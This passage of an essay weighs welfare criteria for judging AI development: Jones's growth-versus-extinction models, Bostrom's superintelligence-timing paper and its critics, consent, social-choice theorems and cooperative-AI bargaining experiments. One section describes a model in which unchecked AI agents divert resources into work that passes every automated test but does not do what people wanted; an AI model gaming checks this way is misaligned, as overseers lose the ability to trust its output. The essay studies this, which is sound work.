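The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today, where a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year. With growth of 10% and an annual risk of 1%, g/δ is 10. The planner therefore runs the system until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

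How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones measures this with γ, the curvature of utility. At γ = 1 utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. At higher values the gains shrink faster, and utility has a fixed ceiling. In the table, consumption today is 1.

| Curvature | Value of a year, v(c) | Consumption at the stopping point | Years of use | Chance of extinction |
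|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, the planner accepts a one in three chance of ending humanity in exchange for making people 55 times richer if humanity survives. With a curvature of 2, the planner accepts only a 4% chance. But if the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, below today's value of 6, and the planner never turns the system on at any of these curvatures. An error of one percentage point in the assumed risk can therefore matter as much as the choice of utility function, and Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

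All three rows use the same criterion, the sum of utility. The formula for curvature describes only how much a person gains from his or her own consumption, though economists use a similar formula for aversion to inequality. Everyone in the model consumes the same amount, so there is no inequality. Jones does not try a different criterion. If an assessor instead added up the square roots of people's lifetime utilities, as one version of the priority view would, the stopping rule would become v(c) = g/(2δ). At an annual risk of 1%, the right-hand side would be 5, so this assessor would never turn the system on, even with logarithmic utility.

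Jones also points out that poorer people have more reason to accept the gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to them. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5. Because that is below 5, they would want to run the system even at an annual risk of 2%, which someone with average consumption would refuse. A planner who uses the average American's value of life has in effect chosen to judge the gamble by the average American's attitude to it.

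### When AI also lengthens lives

In a second model, Jones treats the danger as a single gamble at launch and asks what the highest risk worth taking is. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, or jumps at once to infinity. AI may also halve the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
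|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When the curvature of utility is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption hardly raises the acceptable risk of extinction, because utility has a ceiling and people in rich countries are already close to it. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more. Jones describes them as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both concern how long people live.

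Giving more weight to future generations can make an assessor either more or less cautious. Jones includes people not yet born in his sum of welfare. When he lowers the discount rate so that the future counts for more, the acceptable risk of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, at a curvature of 2, falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because every later generation would live longer too. In his simplest example, doubling everyone's lifespan for ever doubles total welfare, so a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to get it.

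That result assumes that the choice is between developing AI now and never developing it. If people could wait until AI was safer and still have the longer lives, a far-sighted planner would have little reason to hurry. Jones acknowledges that delay might be best while the risk can still fall. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) summarises and extends Jones's work, adding the possibility of pausing. An August 2025 update reported an error in the original code and gave new results in which some pause is optimal in certain cases.

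### Forty years or fourteen hundred

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is mainly about when to launch superintelligence. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He takes a person-affecting view, considering only what would be best for people alive now.

He starts with a choice between launching at once and never launching. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. If a launch succeeds, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. With a probability of failure x, launching increases life expectancy if

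(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever x is below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success raised remaining life expectancy only to 60, it would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be 67%.

The model gives failure a value of zero, but some outcomes might be worse than death. One critic worried that people who control AI might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a tenth of failures left people with 1,400 years as bad as the good years are good, the threshold would fall from 97% to 88%. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everybody, which would raise the tolerable probability of misalignment.

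Bostrom then lets the risk fall while people wait. If the initial risk is p₀, safety work reduces it at a continuous rate r, and the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁, the best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this is negative. For an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
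|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The longest waits come when safety work is moderately effective, because waiting is pointless when it achieves little and a short wait is enough when it achieves a lot. In this model, each year of safety work lowers the starting risk, so the recommended wait shrinks by exactly one year when the calculation is repeated. This answers a critic who asked whether repeating the calculation would produce a three-year wait every year and so prevent a launch forever.

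Other assumptions can lengthen or shorten the best wait. With a 5% yearly reduction in risk, discounting each future year by 3% lengthens it from about 9 years to 15. If life after a launch would also be twice as good, the best wait drops to about 6 years, because delay postpones that better life. Bostrom's more detailed models assume that safety work goes fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence and can study it directly. In these models, the best plan is often to reach that stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

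### Priority for whom?

Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worse-off would bring the best launch date forward, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a failed launch, more to gain from a successful one, and less time to wait for better odds. This conclusion depends on what makes someone badly off. The old get priority if it is having few years left, but the young do if it is having had few years so far.

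On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living far beyond that age adds little. The young then have the most to lose and the least reason to hurry, so the best launch date moves much later. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because old people today are often ill or lonely, which superintelligence could change. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value being alive, but someone can accept that and still think a 20-year-old has a stronger claim to reach seventy than a 90-year-old has to reach a thousand.

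It also matters whether the assessor gives priority according to people's prospects or according to what actually happens to them. Suppose half the population have one year left and the other half have 79, so the average is still 40. The next table applies several criteria to the choice between launching now and never launching. Only the method of adding up years is Bostrom's, and the other figures are calculated from his assumptions. Both versions of the priority view add up square roots of years.

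| Criterion | Launch is better if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| Avoid the worst result | No risk is acceptable |
| Priority view, applied to how long people actually live | 87% |
| Sum of expected years | 97.1% |
| Priority view, applied to people's life expectancy | 98.3% |
| Maximin, applied to people's life expectancy | 99.9% |

The two versions of the priority view move the threshold in opposite directions. An assessor who looks at prospects gives extra weight to people with one year left, who have almost nothing to lose. One who looks at final results gives extra weight to the losses from a failed launch, which leaves everybody with no years. Bostrom's argument that priority favours speed relies on looking at prospects.

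The two senses of maximin differ even more. The first favours the worst-off person, here someone with one year left to live. A launch with a 99.9% risk of disaster raises that person's life expectancy from 1 year to 1.4. It also cuts the life expectancy of someone with 79 years left to 1.4 years, but that loss doesn't count under this sense. The second sense requires avoiding the worst possible result. It rules out a launch however small the risk, unless the world without superintelligence could end in the same disaster, as Bostrom thinks it could.

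### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom leaves the impersonal view for later work, although much of his earlier writing took it. In a 2003 paper, he argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. In his 2026 assumptions, the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year. If we add a 0.1% chance each year that something other than AI destroys humanity, and assume the long-term future is so valuable that only the chance of reaching it matters, the best wait is about 64 years and the risk at launch is just under 2%. On Bostrom's person-affecting view, the best wait was 8.8 years, with a risk of 32%. The added background risk would by itself favour launching sooner, so the longer wait comes from the change of criterion.

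The philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, describes this disagreement by separating "Going Extinct", the process in which people die, from "Being Extinct", the state that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that the first is bad if it involves suffering or early death. On an *equivalence view*, which Torres holds, nothing else about extinction is bad, so humanity's disappearance would not be bad if everybody freely decided not to have children and nobody suffered as a result. On a *further-loss view*, extinction is also bad because of what it prevents. For someone who accepts the total view, this loss could include 10⁵⁸ or more future digital people. Others would mourn the unfinished work of science, or the loss of perhaps the only beings in the universe able to tell right from wrong. A third group, whom Torres calls pro-extinctionists,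 think Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist, but most of them still condemn killing people to bring it about.

Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, the death of 99% of people, and the death of everyone. He held a further-loss view and thought the gap between the second and third was much larger than the gap between the first and second. On an equivalence view, the last 1% of deaths is only as bad as any other 1%.

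Bostrom's models in effect use an equivalence view, since they count only what living people stand to lose. Several critics in online discussions of the paper found this an unacceptable basis for decisions about humanity's survival. One argued that practically any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily, whereas on a purely person-affecting view there is little wrong with that. Bostrom replied that he was not endorsing the view as the whole truth about ethics, and that it might be one part of a more plausible position or one delegation in a moral parliament. He added that governments spend far more on people alive today than on the distant future, so a person-affecting view describes their priorities better than one that counts all possible future people equally.

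He may be right about government spending, but that would only show that governments care less about future people than about present ones. Even limited concern for humanity's survival can change the result. Suppose each living person valued it as much as 1,400 more years of life. In the same example, with the 0.1% background risk left out, the best wait would rise from about 9 years to 25.

### A 97% risk to everyone, or the death of 97%

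The most serious objection to Bostrom's first model starts from a footnote saying that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. A critic imagined killing 97% of people now, for certain, and giving the remaining 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. In the model, this is equivalent to a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone that life expectancy. In both cases, 7.76 billion of eight billion people would be expected to die, and someone who does not know whether she will survive has a 3% chance of a very long life.

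The critic then argues that nearly everyone would find it monstrous to kill 97% of humanity for the benefit of the rest. The critic adds that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because a failed launch would leave nobody, while the surviving 3% could rebuild. The critic concludes that the gamble must be monstrous too.

Bostrom answered that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable. The first model shows only that life expectancy would rise at any risk up to that level, and his later models add considerations that it leaves out. He also gave reasons for treating the two offers differently. Killing people selected by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the expected results are the same. And although a lottery gives people equal chances, someone who cares about equality of results could object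 that it leaves a few with enormously long lives and the rest dead.

The critic replied that the later models have the same problem with smaller numbers. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, the recommended launch still carries a 32% risk, which those models treat like the certain death of 32% of humanity. The critic is right, and the objection also applies to Jones. He notes at the end of his paper that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population, and that people who see extinction as worse would accept less risk.

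However, the critic's conclusion does not follow from the equivalence alone. Killing 97% of people seems monstrous partly because it violates their rights and partly because the survivors gain at the victims' expense. A gamble that everyone faces together may lack one or both of these features. The gamble is worse for future generations but might be better in other ways, and an assessor has to weigh these differences. The comparison does show that anyone who sees an important difference between the two offers must be judging them by more than expected years of life.

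### Who agreed to the operation?

Patients normally agree to risky surgery, but a launch of superintelligence would put eight billion people at risk, many of whom might refuse. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it begins to lift. The driver at least asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would say no.

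In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises Bostrom for not saying "a word about consent". He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also expects most people to reject even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, though he offers no survey to support this. If he is right, a planner who launches AI because it increases life expectancy is overriding what most people want in favour of what she thinks is good for them.

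When another critic raised the patient's preferences, Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but an analysis of the risks and benefits can still inform it, whoever ought to decide about AI. The paper also says that its results do not by themselves support any policy. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not answer someone who thinks that a launch without consent would be impermissible whatever the calculation showed.

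Requiring consent would also expose a conflict that the averages hide. At a 95% risk, a launch raises average life expectancy from 40 years to 70. A child with 80 years ahead would lose 10 years in expectation, and could reasonably complain that others were gambling with her life for their own benefit. A majority vote would not remove this complaint, since side constraints protect people in the minority too. But a person with a fatal disease has not consented to delay either. A defender of negative rights would answer that delay takes nothing from the patient that was already his, whereas a failed launch takes the child's life. Someone who believes in a right to be rescued would find the two complaints harder to distinguish.

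### One parameter for the consumption of machines

Bostrom also leaves out digital minds with moral status, which he groups with other "arcane" considerations. An economic model by Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, shows how much can depend on them. In the model, people can check only part of the work that AI agents do. Some unchecked agents use up real resources to produce work that passes every automated test but fails to do what people wanted. An example is a program that runs perfectly until a hidden flaw brings it down. The model calls this drain on resources X_A. It competes with human consumption, C_Y, and with investment. Total welfare is

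W = ∫ e^(−rt) [U(C_Y) + λV(X_A)] dt

which adds up welfare over time and discounts it at the rate r. U is the welfare people get from their consumption, and V is the value of what the agents consume. The "Identity Parameter", λ, runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 0, AI is only a tool, and everything the agents divert is a loss. At λ = 1, the agents are humanity's descendants, and what they consume is their inheritance. Human consumption could then fall to nothing without making the future worse, provided that the agents' consumption was valuable enough.

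Suppose one policy gives U = 60 and V = 10, while another gives U = 20 and V = 70. The first scores 60 + 10λ and the second 20 + 70λ, so the second is better whenever λ is above two thirds. Two economists who agree on every forecast of output, resource use and human consumption could still disagree about whether the outcome is a catastrophe or a successful handover if they choose different values of λ. With λ = 1, the formula can lead to the same conclusion that the total view reaches about super-beneficiaries. The choice of λ matters less if people keep the drain small. Catalini and colleagues think people might do this by using AI to get better at checking its work.

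The parameter λ combines questions that an assessor would need to answer separately, such as whether AI agents have any welfare and whether it should count as much as a human's. The formula also gives value only to the resources that unchecked, misaligned agents divert. If AI systems can have welfare, the obedient ones presumably can too, but the equation omits their welfare whatever the value of λ.

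## Can any criterion be justified as natural?

An economist who disagrees with a colleague about λ could win the argument by showing that her value, or her whole criterion, is the natural one. People who call a criterion natural may mean any of five things:

- Facts about value make it correct.
- It is the only rule that meets a set of plausible conditions.
- Its ranking does not depend on arbitrary units of measurement.
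- People would agree on it.
- Researchers in a field customarily use it.

The claims that researchers use a rule, that people agree on it, and that it doesn't depend on arbitrary units each need their own evidence. Researchers may use a rule every day that nobody else would agree to, and people may agree on a rule that depends on arbitrary units.

### Facts about value

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morals move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Suppose scientists could measure welfare perfectly and confirmed that it adds up to 123 in future A and 54 in future C. Concluding that A is better would still require the premise that a larger total is better. Someone who judges outcomes by the worst-off could accept every measurement and reject that premise.

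One way to supply the premise is to define "better" as "containing more welfare". A would then be better than C simply because of what the word means. G. E. Moore argued against all such definitions in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Nobody who understands the words can wonder whether an unmarried man is a bachelor, but someone who knows that A contains more welfare can still sensibly ask whether A is better. Moore concluded that the two expressions cannot mean the same thing. His argument applies equally to defining "better" as "better for the worst-off".

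Naturalists, who think that moral facts are among the facts science can study, have a good reply. Two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. "Is water H₂O?" was an open question until chemists investigated and answered it. In the 1980s the philosophers Richard Boyd and Nicholas Sturgeon argued that people might discover what goodness is in a similar way, by testing their moral beliefs against experience and against one another. Boyd suggested that goodness is a cluster of things that meet human needs and tend to support each other, such as health and friendship.

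This reply defeats Moore's argument as a proof that goodness cannot be a natural property, but it does not identify the property. Chemists could start from samples that everyone called water, but people who disagree about A, B and C disagree about which outcomes to call good. In the 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a related objection. Suppose people on another planet use the word "good" to guide their choices, as we do, but their use of it tracks the welfare of the worst-off, while ours tracks total welfare. If "good" worked like "water", the two groups would be talking about different things and would have nothing to disagree about. Yet they would surely disagree about whether to bring about A or C.

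Other moral realists accept Hume's gap but deny that it matters. Moore thought goodness was a real property that no science could detect. Parfit later argued that some moral claims are true in much the way mathematical claims are, and that people can recognise them by careful thought. If so, one criterion may be correct whatever anybody believes. But Sidgwick, Nozick, Rawls and Parfit all thought carefully and reached different criteria, and moral philosophy has no accepted method of proof to decide between them. An assessor who believes that facts about value favour her criterion may be right, but to persuade anyone else she still has to argue for the criterion itself.

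Edgeworth's unit of welfare, the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice, relies on a moral premise that is easily mistaken for a measurement. A psychologist might count the noticeable steps between misery and bliss, but the count would not establish that every step matters equally, whoever experiences it. If a developer built a digital mind that could distinguish 1,000 steps where a human distinguishes ten, this premise would make the digital mind's full range of happiness count for a hundred times as much as the human's.

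### Arrow's theorem

People who cannot agree on a criterion might agree on conditions that any criterion should meet. If only one rule met them all, it would have a claim to be natural in the second sense. Kenneth Arrow tried this in 1951 for rules that use nothing except each person's ranking of the outcomes. For two or more people and at least three outcomes, he set these conditions:

- *Unlimited domain*: the rule gives a complete and consistent social ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
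- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone ranks one outcome above another, so does the social ranking.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the social ranking of two outcomes depends only on how people rank those two.
- *No dictator*: there is nobody whose strict preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four. Among futures A, B and C, majority voting picks B, because groups 2 and 3 prefer B to A and groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C. But if three people rank three outcomes x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y, majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, so voting produces no consistent ranking.

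Sen showed in 1970 that knowing the size of each person's gains does not help if they cannot be compared with other people's gains. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) explain in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that the independence condition requires a rule to rank any two outcomes using only people's well-being in those two. One person's two well-being numbers show which outcome is better for that person but not by how much, because the size of a gain is meaningful only relative to another gain.

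A proof by the economists Claude d’Aspremont and Louis Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, makes the source of the trouble easy to see:

1. If nobody can compare one person's welfare level with another's, adding a constant to one person's numbers must not change the ranking. Together with the other conditions, this forces the rule to rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare whenever the weighted sums differ.
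2. Suppose two people both have positive weights, say equal ones. A reform gives the first person 3 units and takes 1 from the second, so the rule approves it.
3. If nobody can compare units either, multiplying the second person's numbers by ten must not change the ranking. But the loss is now 10, and the rule rejects the reform.
4. The contradiction disappears only if a single person has all the weight, and that person is a dictator.

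A rule that treats people alike therefore has to compare them somehow.

### How the permitted comparisons select the rule

D’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, asked which rules become possible once an assessor may make some comparisons. Their rules start from numbers for each person's welfare rather than from rankings. They keep unlimited domain and independence, now applied to the numbers, and use four more conditions:

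- *Strong Pareto*: if an outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody, it is better.
- *Anonymity*: the ranking stays the same when people swap places.
- *Separability*: people whose welfare is the same in every outcome do not affect the ranking.
- *Minimal equity*: the rule is not *leximax*, the reverse of leximin, which gives absolute priority to the best-off.

A final condition specifies which changes to the numbers count as relabelling, like switching a thermometer from Celsius to Fahrenheit. The rule must give the same ranking before and after such a change. Given the other conditions, this one determines the result.

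| What an assessor can compare | Relabelling that must not matter | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing between people | A different zero and unit for each person | Dictatorship |
| Gains | A different zero for each person, with a shared unit | Sum |
| Levels | Any order-preserving change, the same for everyone | Leximin |
| Each person's distance from a fixed zero, as a ratio | A different unit for each person | Nash product |

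The proof for the sum, which goes back to the mathematician John Milnor, needs neither separability nor minimal equity. The outcomes (9, 1) and (4, 6), for example, have the same total. Anonymity allows an assessor to reorder each list from low to high, which gives (1, 9) and (4, 6). Because each person's zero is arbitrary, she may also subtract 1 from the first number in both lists and 6 from the second, which leaves (0, 3) and (3, 0). Reordering again makes the lists identical, so the two outcomes are equally good. The same steps work for any two lists with equal totals, and strong Pareto then ranks a larger total above a smaller one.

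The result is very different if only the order of welfare levels means anything, because an assessor may then change the numbers as long as their order stays the same. Suppose a reform raises a worse-off person from 10 to 11 and lowers a better-off person from 90 to 60. Relabelling 10, 11, 60 and 90 as 10, 59, 60 and 61 changes the gain from 1 to 49 and the loss from 30 to 1. Since the rule cannot use the sizes of gains and losses, it must favour either the worse-off person in every such conflict or the better-off person in every one. Minimal equity rules out the latter.

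The economist Peter Hammond extends this from two people to many. Compare (5, 50, 50) with (6, 40, 40). Moving from the first to (5.5, 40, 50) helps the worst-off person and hurts only one other person, and so does moving from there to (6, 40, 40), so each step is an improvement. An assessor can split the change into steps like these however many people lose. The worst-off person's interest therefore prevails over everyone else's combined, and if the worst-off are tied, the next worst-off decides. This rule is called leximin. D'Aspremont and Gevers compare it to a dictatorship that belongs to a rank instead of a named individual.

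To justify the Nash product, the assessor assumes that each person's welfare lies above a meaningful zero but is measured in a separate unit. The proof for the sum works here too once the assessor replaces every welfare level with its logarithm. Multiplying a person's welfare by ten adds a constant to its logarithm, so separate units for the levels become separate zeros for the logarithms. The rule must then add the logarithms, which ranks outcomes the same way as multiplying the levels.

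### Multiplying the third group's units by ten

Suppose nobody knows how group 3's units of welfare compare with those of the other groups. One statistician records group 3's welfare in A, B and C as 3, 12 and 16. Another describes the same lives using a unit a tenth of the size, and records 30, 120 and 160.

With the second set, the sums are 150 for A, 190 for B and 198 for C, so C replaces A as the best future by sum. Group 2 now has the lowest number in all three futures, so the minimums are 20, 30 and 18, and B replaces C as the best by minimum. The products are all ten times as large as before, so B still has the highest product.

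The product depends instead on where zero lies. Suppose the assessor has put zero 20 points too high, so every group's true level is 20 points above the recorded one. The products become 110,400 for A, 96,000 for B and 54,720 for C, so A ranks first. If she has put zero 5 points too low, group 3 has a welfare of −2 in A and the formula no longer applies. The next table gives the winner under each rule, with its score.

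| Change to the original numbers | Sum | Minimum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A (123) | C (16) | B (14,400) |
| Multiply group 3's by ten | C (198) | B (30) | B (144,000) |
| Add 20 to group 3's | A (143) | B (30) | A (46,000) |
| Add 20 to everyone's | A (183) | C (36) | A (110,400) |

An assessor who uses the product of welfare levels doesn't have to compare units of welfare between people, but she does have to set a zero. It might be the level at which a life is barely worth living, the welfare each group would have had without AI, or the worst outcome each group could face. These levels can differ greatly, and d'Aspremont and Gevers stress that fixing a zero for everyone already introduces some information that is comparable between people.

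Each rule is therefore natural in the third sense only if we make a particular assumption about what people can compare. Someone who believes that units of welfare are comparable will think the second statistician's figures are mistaken and has no reason to give up the sum because of them, though the arithmetic cannot show whether units of welfare are in fact comparable.

### When an assessor can compare more

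In their 1977 paper, d'Aspremont and Gevers doubt that anyone who accepts comparisons of welfare between people would accept only one kind. An assessor who can tell that one person is worse off than another can usually also say something about who would gain more. They call full comparability, which allows comparisons of both levels and gains, the "only natural form of invariance" in that case. They also reject the argument that leximin is preferable because it needs less information, as they think this saving would be illusory.

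But full comparability, the most believable assumption about information, no longer selects a single rule. Blackorby and Bossert report that for three or more people, the common conditions then allow only leximin and rules that rank outcomes by total welfare whenever the totals differ. Full comparability therefore doesn't settle the dispute between utilitarians and defenders of the worst-off.

Replacing minimal equity with *continuity*, the condition that tiny changes in welfare should not make the ranking jump, settles the choice in favour of the sum. Leximin ranks (3, 100) above (3, 5), but it reverses the ranking if the 3 in (3, 100) falls to 2.999. A utilitarian will find that absurd. A defender of leximin can answer that absolute priority for the worst-off means exactly this, so continuity is hardly neutral.

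If the numbers carry still more information, more rules qualify. When everyone's welfare has a shared unit and a meaningful zero, the conditions together with continuity allow a family of formulas, including the priority formulas with an aversion g between 0 and 1, but do not determine which g to use. Dropping separability allows other rules, such as the rank-weighted ones behind the Gini index. A telic egalitarian has a reason to drop it, because how unequal a society is depends partly on people whom a change does not affect. D'Aspremont's *Welfarism and Interpersonal Comparisons* likewise concludes that judging outcomes by welfare leads to several criteria, which require different comparisons.

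A deeper reason not to treat these theorems as proofs that a rule is morally correct is that the rule they select depends on what can be measured. Suppose a government can tell that a suffering digital mind is worse off than a contented human, but cannot compare the sizes of their gains. The conditions lead to leximin, so the government puts the digital mind first. Then a new scanner makes gains comparable but casts doubt on the comparison of levels. The same conditions now lead to the sum, and the government may have to give priority to super-beneficiaries. It is hard to believe that the scanner has changed what makes an outcome good when it has only changed what the government knows. The theorems are useful for showing which criteria cannot be applied given limits on measurement, but they give no reason to think that the remaining criterion is the right one.

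Harsanyi's theorem does not avoid the need for comparisons either, because it leaves the weights open.

### What people would agree on

Agreement might justify a criterion even if no fact or theorem does. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who cannot communicate often coordinate on a *focal point*, an option that stands out to everyone. Two strangers who must divide $100 will usually think of $50 each.

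Focal points are easy to find when the parties' positions are symmetric. Suppose two players want to attend a concert together. One gets 3 from Bach and 2 from Stravinsky, the other gets 2 and 3, and both get nothing if they go to different concerts. Tossing a coin gives each an expected 2.5, and every impartial welfare formula that respects the Pareto principle recommends it. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, change the payoffs so that the symmetry disappears:

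| Agreement | Player 1 | Player 2 | Sum | Nash product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4 | 1 | **5** | 4 | 1 |
| Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | **2** |
| Fair coin | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | **4.5** | 1.5 |

Each rule now recommends a different agreement, and each player can defend a favourite on principle. The problem of units also returns. If we multiply player 2's payoffs by four, the sum picks Stravinsky and the minimum picks Bach, while the product still picks the coin.

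Stastny and colleagues trained AI agents separately, with learning methods meant to produce cooperation, and then paired them in such games to test what happens when their standards of fairness differ. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the paired agents usually cooperated. In asymmetric bargaining games, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together if they had the same welfare formula, and much worse if they had different ones. In one game, where agents collected coins on a grid, an agent sometimes punished its partner for trying to follow a different impartial formula, as if that were cheating.

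The researchers then built agents that could accept several formulas and switch when a partner seemed to be following a different one. In the repeated concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents had no acceptable formula in common. But an agent willing to follow either the sum or a formula that penalises inequality ended up following the second whenever its partner would accept nothing else. The agreement depended on which agent was less flexible, so it isn't evidence that the formula was fairer.

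These were small games with two players who knew each other's payoffs, so they are weak evidence of how often real systems would clash. But they show that agents can fail to cooperate even when each follows a reasonable principle. Developers therefore have a practical reason to settle on a common rule, much as drivers need to keep to the same side of the road. That reason applies to any rule they can settle on, so it does not make one rule better than another.

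People may find it easier to agree on what to exclude. Stastny and colleagues compare two possible agreements with payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second has a lower total, a lower minimum and more inequality, and no impartial formula recommends it. Player 2 would get slightly more from it but could not defend it on principle. Agreeing on what to exclude narrows the options, but it does not rule out A, B or C, because each ranks first on some impartial formula.

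Hypothetical agreement has a similar limit, since Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance.

### Natural by custom

Researchers often call a choice natural simply because their field makes it regularly. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study how many questions a language model should ask a user before it produces an email, an image or a travel plan. They score the results with the one-parameter family that runs from the sum to the minimum as inequality aversion, γ, increases. They call 0, 1 and infinity "natural choices" of γ; these values give the sum, the Nash product and maximin.

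The three values are all natural in the sense that they are simple and correspond to well-known rules. But a different one of the futures A, B and C is best under each value, so calling them natural doesn't help us choose between them.

Park and colleagues present γ as a way to express different ethical priorities, and one of their tests shows that it changes the best number of questions to ask people about their preferences. In the test, based on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, a program asked about some kinds and then predicted which ones each person liked. Each question took away 0.3 of a point, and each wrong guess took away 1. The best number of questions was four when γ was 0, nine when it was 5, and ten when it was 10. Asking more questions reduced average utility but protected people with unusual tastes.

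The price of a question can matter as much as γ. Suppose a user has n preferences, the model asks about k of them at a cost of c each, and it guesses all the rest wrong. That user's utility is

n − ck − (n − k) = (1 − c)k

In their theoretical model, Park and colleagues set c at 1, so this worst-off user gets 0 however many questions the program asks. Maximin then gives no reason to ask anything, and they find that the best number of questions eventually falls to zero as γ grows. In the sushi test c is 0.3, so the same user gets 0.7k and does best when the program asks all ten. The best policy under maximin changes from asking nothing to asking everything because c, the exchange rate between a question and a mistake, has changed. The researchers state that c need not be 1, but a reader who looked only at the choice of γ would miss its effect.

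The location of zero matters here as well. To prove a result about maximin, Park and colleagues add 1 to every utility "without loss of generality". This doesn't change which policy maximin selects, since it raises everyone equally, but it can change which policy the Nash product selects. Suppose one policy gives two users 0 and 6, and another gives them 2 each. Adding 1 to every utility makes the products 7 and 9, so the second policy wins. Adding 10 instead makes them 160 and 144, so the first wins.

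Researchers can also present a choice as a convention of theory. Kumar and colleagues justify the floor of zero in their Societal Stability Score by citing a "standard assumption" that social welfare cannot be negative. Welfare economists make no such general assumption, and Blackorby and Bossert discuss formulas that give extra weight to welfare below zero. Without the floor, rules that told the agents to sabotage their opponents would have scored about −0.07, and a group that fought constantly and produced nothing would have scored −0.2. With the floor, both score zero, so the researchers could not use the score to tell whether one set of destructive rules was worse than another.

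Shared conventions are still useful because they let readers compare results across papers, and because researchers are likely to know the faults of a rule that many of them have used. That is a reason to report the customary measure alongside others, but not to treat its results as settled.

### Which rights?

A criterion based on rights seems to avoid most of these difficulties. An assessor can exclude future D, where one group loses its political rights, without comparing anyone's welfare. D'Aspremont and Gevers suggest that she might remove outcomes that violate human rights before ranking the rest.

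To do so, she has to reject a condition called *Pareto indifference*, which requires two outcomes to be equally good if everyone has the same welfare in both. Blackorby and Bossert defend the condition by arguing that a society without it risks making "empty gestures", changes that benefit nobody and may do harm. A defender of rights can answer that restoring someone's vote is not an empty gesture, even if that person would have been just as happy without it.

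She faces the same difficulty when she decides which rights to protect, because choosing a list of rights can decide between the futures just as choosing a welfare formula can. Suppose A is the future that markets would produce, while B and C require heavy taxes on the owners of AI systems. A list like Nozick's, with strong property rights and no right to a minimum income, permits A and may forbid B and C. A list that guarantees everyone a welfare of at least 10 forbids A and permits B and C. A list without political rights permits D.

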